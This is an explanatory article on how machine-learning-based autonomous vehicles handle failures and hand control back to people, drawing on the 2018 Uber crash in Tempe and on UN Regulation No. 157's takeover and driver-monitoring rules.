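# Human–machine interaction and failure handling in autonomous systems that use machine learning

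## Background: people, learned components and ways to fail safely

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task in the physical world without a person controlling each step. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others include factory robots that work beside people and aircraft that can fly or land themselves. The idea is older than machine learning. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run its trains without human control, but barriers keep the public off its tracks and a signalling system governs every movement. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that road vehicles and factory robots lack these protections. Their surroundings are complex, keep changing and are only partly visible to the sensors.

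McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as working in a repeating cycle. It senses its surroundings, builds a representation of them, decides what to do and acts, and the action changes what it senses next. In a self-driving car, a camera supplies pixels, one program labels a patch of them as a cyclist, another plans a path around the cyclist, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan. A *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules, now often does the labelling and sometimes the planning.

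### Learned components and silent failure

Developers write ordinary control software to meet a written requirement, such as the pressure at which a valve must open, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody has a comparable written requirement for recognising a pedestrian, so developers collect large numbers of labelled images, and the training process extracts a rule from them. The objectives are then "not directly defined", as McDermid and colleagues put it, but implicit in the data. If the images contain few wheelchair users after dark, the requirement has a gap there that a reviewer cannot find by reading the code.

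Engineers can trust a learned component only on inputs that resemble its training data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, describes two ways a component can receive other inputs. The training data may cover the intended conditions poorly, or someone may use the system in conditions it was not designed for. The simplest check for such inputs records the smallest and largest value of each input feature in the training data and flags any input with a value outside those ranges. This check needs little computation, but it can miss unfamiliar combinations of values within the ranges and flag harmless inputs just outside them. Another method, which needs more computation, trains several models from different starting points and treats high uncertainty among them as a warning. With either method, someone has to decide how unusual an input must be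 to trigger a warning and justify that threshold.

A *silent failure* is a wrong output that triggers no check or error signal. It often comes with high stated confidence. Conventional computers can also fail silently. The Safety-Critical Systems Club mentions graphics processors in which a hardware fault corrupts a result and leaves no obvious trace. But learned components are wrong far more often, and they can be wrong when nothing has broken. If every incorrect output counts as a failure, the Club expects even the best learned components to have an error rate orders of magnitude above that of traditional safety-critical software.

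The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles, uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by a malfunction and "operational safety" for hazards "without system faults", such as missed or false detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse. The regulation also requires a vehicle to diagnose its own faults, but a vehicle that has just failed to detect a pedestrian may pass all of these self-checks.

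Nobody can test every possible input, so developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Club's list of objectives and SACE, a method from the University of York, are two guides to what a safety case for an autonomous system should contain.

### The people around the machine

Safety engineers have to consider more people than the operator. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from York, covers a robot's operators and third parties who share its surroundings. The European Commission adds a driverless vehicle's passengers and the police officers, road workers and emergency crews with whom the vehicle must interact safely. Engineers also have to consider maintenance staff.

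A machine may need up to four kinds of information about any of them: whether someone is there (presence), what condition they are in (state), what they are about to do (intention), and what they want the machine to do (instruction). The entries below are examples.

| Group | Presence | State | Intention | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | In the seat, or connected remotely | Awake and watching | About to take control | A command to stop |
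| Passengers | Anyone still inside | Seated, ill, trapped | About to open a door | A request to stop or get out |
| Bystanders | Near, behind or under the machine | Child or adult, upright or fallen | About to step into the road | A wave to go ahead |
| Police, road workers and emergency crews | At the scene | Directing traffic or busy with a casualty | Where the ambulance needs to go | A hand signal or a spoken order |
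| Maintenance staff | Within reach of moving parts | Still working or finished | About to restart the machine | A lock against movement |

Even detecting whether anyone is present takes deliberate design. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a self-parking feature that does not allow occupants may run only when no person or animal is inside the car. Interpreting people's instructions is harder, because a police officer's raised hand can overrule a green light. Errors also affect people who never chose to interact with the machine. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* reports that a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped across a road and delayed emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it.

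People also need information about the machine. For example, a pedestrian watches a car's path and speed to guess whether it will give way. Both people and machines need an up-to-date understanding of what is around them, what it is doing and what it will do next, which is usually called *situational awareness*.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human *in the loop* approves each action before the machine carries it out. A human *on the loop* lets the machine act but watches it and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can correct it in time.

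One job can combine these roles. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, an operator on board a driverless vehicle may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, which puts the operator in the loop, and may order the moving vehicle to stop, which is an on-the-loop power. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe. Neither operator may drive the vehicle. The remote operator's role is *remote assistance*, in which a distant person responds to the vehicle's queries or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control. In *remote driving*, the distant person steers, accelerates and brakes directly. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the machine to a person, at the request of either.

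These labels describe a person's assigned role, which may differ from what they are actually doing. A supervisor who is assigned to be on the loop is out of it if they have spent the last ten seconds looking at a phone.

### Where the system should work

Designers limit the problem by building the system for a restricted set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic), called its *operational design domain*. Under the European Commission's rules, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, and the vehicle must detect them, anticipate crossing them, and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one. The conditions it must detect include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road.

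Unlike a machine's stated operating limits, the boundary of its training data has not been defined. A car can be on a permitted road, in permitted weather, at a permitted hour, and still meet an object unlike anything in its training set. McDermid and colleagues also call it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside its stated limits. Their method requires a plan for operation outside those limits, in particular where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

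### Kinds of fallback

A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the normal function is no longer reliable. Traditionally, it is a person. This option takes the least design work but places the greatest demands on the person, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that nobody can make a system safe by making unreasonable demands of people.

A simpler controller can also take over. The Club describes one arrangement in which a high-performance learned channel runs beside a channel of traditional software that is always safe but may be very slow or limited. A switch selects which channel controls the machine. This is attractive because it moves much of the burden of proof to the simple channel and the switch, which engineers know how to check. In *run-time assurance*, which works on the same principle, a checked monitor watches an unproven controller in operation and switches to a proven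 backup before the machine breaks a safety limit. The switch is difficult to design because it has to catch wrong outputs without rejecting so many good ones that the learned channel becomes pointless.

Sometimes the machine can continue operating in a limited way. For example, the European Commission describes temporarily lowering the maximum speed in response to bad weather or a failure. Driving more slowly leaves more time for every later step, but it does not help a component that cannot recognise the object at any speed.

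When a road vehicle's automated system cannot continue, it should as a last resort reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state such as a stop out of traffic. European rules require the vehicle to slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. The vehicle may set off again only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

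### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car in a live motorway lane is itself a hazard, and whether it has reached a minimal risk condition is disputed. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) examines the question in a critique of J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation. At level 3 the car drives but a person must take over when necessary, while at level 4 the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

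If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best outcome available. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car still rolls and steers, but it stops in the lane because the software can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The essay calls this the *attainable* condition, in contrast to the *expected* condition, which a working system could have achieved with the same car on the same road. Falling short of the expected condition counts as a failure, even if an excusable one. Without this standard, the definition would be circular, because any car that can stop at all would reach its own minimal risk condition, and level 3 would be no different from level 4.

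The argument is persuasive, but regulators have not settled the point. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists possible end states, from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, and notes that the rules prescribe none of them. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the text at the time, observed that a manufacturer would not have to report a vehicle that completed its stop in an unsafe place. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object.

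Stopping at a level crossing is more dangerous than stopping in a motorway lane, because a train cannot steer around a car. On 7 March 2026, the warning lights at a crossing in Austin began to flash as an empty robotaxi approached. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates the car, said it could not stop before the barrier arm without risking a rear-end collision, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026). The car stopped between the arm and the rails. Waymo said it was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and out of danger, but Land Line noted that Texas guidance is to stop at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) away.

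On 17 November 2026, another Waymo car in San Diego stopped on the tram tracks themselves, apparently after a wrong turn, while the barriers came down. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* reports that it then reversed through a lowered barrier and cleared the rails as the train approached. Station guards said that two passengers had already got out, according to the Bosnian news site Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. As far as these reports show, neither car was making an emergency stop after a failure, but a car whose only fallback was to stand still would have stayed on the tracks.

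*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses an aircraft in flight as its example of a process that cannot be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. The paper's larger subject is who would do the stabilising.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. She observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and so automate what they can. The operator must then monitor the automated tasks and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including some of the hardest in the plant.

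Automation erodes the skill and knowledge that operators need to take over. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around its target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has had no such preparation.

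Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms must do it, which leaves open the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Researchers later called part of this problem *automation complacency*, the decline in a person's monitoring of a machine that usually works. The problem also leads to Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

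The half-hour figure does not apply directly to driving, because her paper relies on other people's studies and a city street offers more to look at than a steady dial. Her remedies included regular hands-on control, simulator practice, and automatic response wherever a failure develops within seconds. If a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but when a learned component mislabels a pedestrian with high confidence, the failure is hard to notice.

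### A time budget for a takeover

Bainbridge's operators sometimes had minutes to respond. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a hazard lies 100 m ahead. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 400 ÷ 12, or about 33 m.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
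| The car detects a hazard that it cannot handle | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| The alert reaches the person | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| The person looks up, understands and responds | 2.5 s | 50 m |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | 3.3 s | 33 m |
| Total | 7.3 s | 113 m |

The handover fails because the person starts braking with 20 m left, about 13 m too late to stop before the hazard. The car reaches the hazard at nearly 13 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

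A person who responded in 1.8 seconds would just manage to stop the car in time, as would the original person if the car had been travelling at 18 m/s. If the car braked by itself as soon as it detected the hazard, it would stop after 53 m, or after 70 m at the gentler 4 m/s² of the European rules. All these calculations assume that the car detects the hazard. After a silent failure, the car neither detects the hazard nor alerts the person, who has to notice it unaided while the car travels another 20 m each second.

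## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian misread and a safety driver looking away

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed in this silent way and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The main fallback was the *safety driver*, Rafaela Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat and whose job was to watch the car drive itself and take over if it made a mistake.

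Most of the evidence comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal fault.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 18 km test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The road was dry and had working streetlights. Herzberg had left the central median more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk and was walking from left to right towards the car's lane. She was about 107 m ahead when the radar first detected her. The table is based on the car's log, with speeds converted from miles per hour.

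| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
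| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
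| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### Why detection led to no response

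The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the typical behaviour of objects of that kind. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would probably continue along it. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. It had no typical behaviour for an unknown object, so it assumed that the object would stay where it was. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software never had much more than a second of her movement on which to base a prediction.

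A learned component may well fail to distinguish consistently between a bicycle and a person pushing one, but discarding the object's earlier positions was a design choice. If the software had kept them, they would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever its label.

A correct label might not have been enough either. The software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it continuously labelled that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. It used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to look out for them, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people on the road. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

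The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, searched for another path or waited for the safety driver to act. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

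Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only slightly, from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h.

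The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not prioritize between their commands. For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because braking gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

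Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had removed an independent backup that, as the NTSB noted, was in some respects better at avoiding collisions than Uber's own software.

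### Where the safety driver was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez. According to the NTSB, the car was moving for 31.5 of its nearly 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

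Records from a video service show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for logging events, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later gave a different explanation for why her eyes were off the road. They said she was reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

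About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software warned the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. The alert for the crash itself came only 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could have prevented the collision only by noticing the hazard herself.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one ready to take over and the other logging events on a laptop. It then simplified the logging with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the remaining person now had to look away from the road to log events, and no longer had a colleague who could spot hazards and whose presence was a reminder of the job.

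Uber banned phone use, but it seldom checked its camera recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these checks, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

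### Automation complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research in which people were worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures were rare, so people can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, thought her earlier successful trips explained why she took such a risk. He saw the same complacency in Uber's managers, who removed the second person from the cars when testing seemed to be going well.

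Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention does not explain Vasquez's inattention well. Her 26.5-second glance came only about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads, and she had looked towards the console several times before that. More likely, she had learned over several months that she rarely had to intervene.

One trip cannot prove this, because the investigators had no comparable measurements from her first weeks in the job or from her ordinary driving. People also look at phones in cars with no automation. The 18 other violations suggest a wider problem, but the checks were too irregular to show how common it was.

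### Findings and legal outcome

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that Vasquez was distracted by her phone and so failed to monitor the road and the software. It cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

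The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The median she crossed had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, put more emphasis on the company. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority.

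The courts dealt only with Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, avoiding a lawsuit that might have set a precedent on liability, as Fortune (2018) noted. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*. The prosecutor recommended in a letter that the police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported.

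Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and said a crash was bound to happen eventually. According to LAist, the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

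### Was the task possible?

When prosecutors charged Vasquez, Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' objection that the case left out her employer and the designers of the car and the road. In *Death By Uber 3*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that people who passively monitor a reliable machine inevitably lose vigilance and respond more slowly, and that Uber cut the crew to one despite warnings from some of its employees. His *Death By Uber 4* criticises the NTSB for recognising this loss of vigilance and then naming Vasquez as the probable cause. It also objects to the term "automation complacency" because the term locates the fault in the person's head.

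An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. By its analysis, the driver might not have noticed her until the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, but could still have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

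That estimate looks cautious. Two seconds before impact, the car was about 38 m away, and at the deceleration police calculated for that road, it needed about 21 m to stop. Even if Green is right that supervisors respond more slowly than ordinary drivers, there was some time to spare. Vasquez also looked repeatedly at a phone, which her employer's rules prohibited, so she did more than let her attention drift.

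But the reply concerns what an attentive person could have done in those few seconds, not whether Uber could rely on someone to stay attentive, alone, over months of uneventful trips. Vasquez can be responsible for breaking the rule and Uber for depending on a rule it barely enforced. Uber's part matters more for the design of a fallback, because with a different person in the seat, the alert would have come just as late and the recordings would still have gone largely unchecked.

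### What developers changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). According to the NTSB, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. When the safety driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

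The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

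In July 2018 Pennsylvania issued voluntary guidance that called for a second person in the car or extra training for tests above 25 mph. By the time of the NTSB report, every developer testing in the state used two people. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Some of its competitors, including Cruise, later removed the safety driver. A Cruise car with nobody at the wheel struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

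## Handing control back to a driver: UN Regulation No. 157

The safety driver in Tempe had to watch the road throughout the trip. Since 2021, a UN rule has allowed drivers on some motorways to stop watching, but the car must alert them in time to take over. The rule covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. They are level 3 systems on SAE's scale, or *conditional automation*.

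*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lets a driver switch the system on only where the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system to traffic jams. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The regulation has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

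### Checking that the driver is available

The driver is allowed to watch a film but must still be able to take over, so the car has to check that they are available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must ask them to take over. It must also look for signs that the driver is awake and responsive, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. At least two of these signs must each have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it starts a formal request to take over.

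These limits allow a fairly long delay. If a driver loses consciousness just after the last confirmation, 30 seconds may pass before the warning and another 15 before the request. The car then waits at least 10 more seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds, and the delay is acceptable only because the car is still doing all the driving.

### From request to standstill

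UNECE calls the request a *transition demand*. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event if nobody responds. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or any fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

The table shows what happens if the driver does nothing. The distances assume the car holds its speed for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's limit for an ordinary stop.

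| Time since the demand | What the car must do | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspend films and other such content on its displays | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and include a vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switch on the hazard lights and begin to stop | 167 m | 361 m |
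| 14 s (from 60 km/h) or 19 s (from 130 km/h) | Reach a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The final step is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition. After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre without the 10-second wait. It must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its current lane. It normally waits three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before beginning a lane change. Once stationary, it may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot switch the system back on until the next engine start.

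To end the automation during a demand to take over, the driver must either override the system with the controls while holding the wheel, or take hold of the wheel while the car confirms that they are attentive. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically change to a lesser form of continuous assistance. This prevents a driver from believing that the car is still steering when it is only holding its speed, or the reverse.

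### When there is no time to ask

At 130 km/h, the car travels more than half a kilometre during the full sequence, which is farther than a car's sensors can usually recognise an obstacle. The driver therefore cannot be the fallback for a sudden hazard. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car must perform an *emergency manoeuvre*, braking as hard as necessary or swerving when appropriate. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay doing so until the danger has passed. Uber's test car, in contrast, suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency.

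The regulation also specifies some collisions that the car must avoid. One formula covers a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead:

*time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

Here *v* is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that difference over a distance of *v*² ÷ 12, which the car would cover in *v* ÷ 12 seconds at its original closing speed. The remaining 0.35 seconds gives the car time to react. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. A person looking up from a film would have little chance of avoiding a collision at that distance, but the car must avoid one whenever the gap is larger, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

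The requirement for pedestrians is weaker. The car must avoid hitting an unobstructed person who crosses at up to 5 km/h, but only when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds it must have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". People do get out of broken-down cars on these roads, even though pedestrians should not be there.

Every step of this sequence depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. UNECE requires continuous self-checks for faults and for loss of sensor range, but these may miss a silent failure. If a learned component mistakes a stationary lorry for an overhead sign, the car may neither issue a transition demand nor begin an emergency manoeuvre. A supervising driver might notice the lorry, but a level 3 driver is allowed to look elsewhere, so the car needs an independent way to catch the error, such as a second type of sensor.

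### How a camera judges a driver

Most cars that monitor the driver's face use a small camera on the steering column or dashboard, with infrared lamps so that it works at night. A neural network finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids. The software uses these points to calculate which way the head is turned. It then estimates gaze direction from the pupil's position and compares it with a map of the cabin, which includes the windscreen, mirrors and central screen.

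If the driver's eyes are 70 cm from the steering wheel, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about 6 cm. That could be enough to confuse looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel with looking at the road.

To detect drowsiness, the software tracks the eyelids over time. A common measure is how much of the time, over a minute or so, they cover at least 80% of the pupil. Long blinks are another sign, and eyes that stay closed for a second or more may indicate a microsleep. Readiness to drive is harder to estimate. The software has to infer it from gaze, posture, hand position and recent behaviour.

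The camera system is therefore also a learned component, and its training labels become less reliable as the driver's state becomes harder to observe. Developers can label gaze accurately by asking people to look at known points. Labels for drowsiness often come from people's own ratings or from observers watching video, who may disagree. Developers can't observe readiness directly, so they have to choose a substitute, such as how well people drove after taking over.

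Sunglasses that block infrared light hide the driver's eyes from the camera, and reflections on ordinary glasses can too. A hat, a hand or low sun may also obscure part of the face. UNECE's rules deal fairly well with a camera that cannot see the driver, because the car must give a warning whenever it can monitor fewer than two signs that the driver is available. They offer less protection when the system is confident but wrong, such as when it classifies closed eyes as open. Requiring two signs helps only if their errors are independent, and the system may detect both a blink and a head movement from the same image.

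UN negotiators are working on some of these weaknesses in the separate rules for drowsiness warnings. According to a meeting report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, they have discussed mandatory microsleep detection and how well systems work when eyewear hides the driver's eyes.

A daydreaming driver can pass as attentive even if the camera measures everything correctly. Regulation No. 157 counts drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or directing their head movement mainly at the driving task. Someone staring through the windscreen while thinking about work meets the first criterion. Aircraft designers face a similar difficulty in detecting the state of a lone pilot.

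### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Average takeover times clustered around 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. They ranged from under 1 second in one experimental condition to nearly 20 seconds in another.

A 10-second wait may be too short for some drivers, because these figures are averages for groups of participants. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions happen at the slow end of the distribution. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. Someone who has used the system every day for a year without a request may respond quite differently, as Bainbridge's work on monitoring would suggest.

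In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, people tended to respond faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Mean takeover times and their standard deviations were closely correlated, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to make some drivers very slow. UNECE's requirement to suspend films when the takeover demand starts therefore removes one likely cause of delay, although it does not cover the driver's own phone.

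The average takeover time is hard to interpret because it depends on urgency. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, so a long takeover may reflect a careful look around, and a short one may reflect panic. The meta-analysis measured takeover time, not the quality of the driving that followed. Its comparisons between studies are also correlational, as Martens and Zhang note.

Regaining situational awareness takes longer than reaching the controls. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

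The participants were looking at a monitor and did not have to drive, so these are not takeover times. They still suggest that a driver can have both hands on the wheel after 3 seconds and not know whether the next lane is safe to enter. Steering also takes time to recover. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position after the automation switched off.

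Ten seconds is therefore probably enough for most people to take control of the car and keep it in its lane, but it leaves little time for someone who must immediately change lanes in heavy traffic. A driver who looks at the road and takes the wheel after 3 seconds also ends the demand immediately, so the car does not keep driving itself for the remaining 7 seconds.

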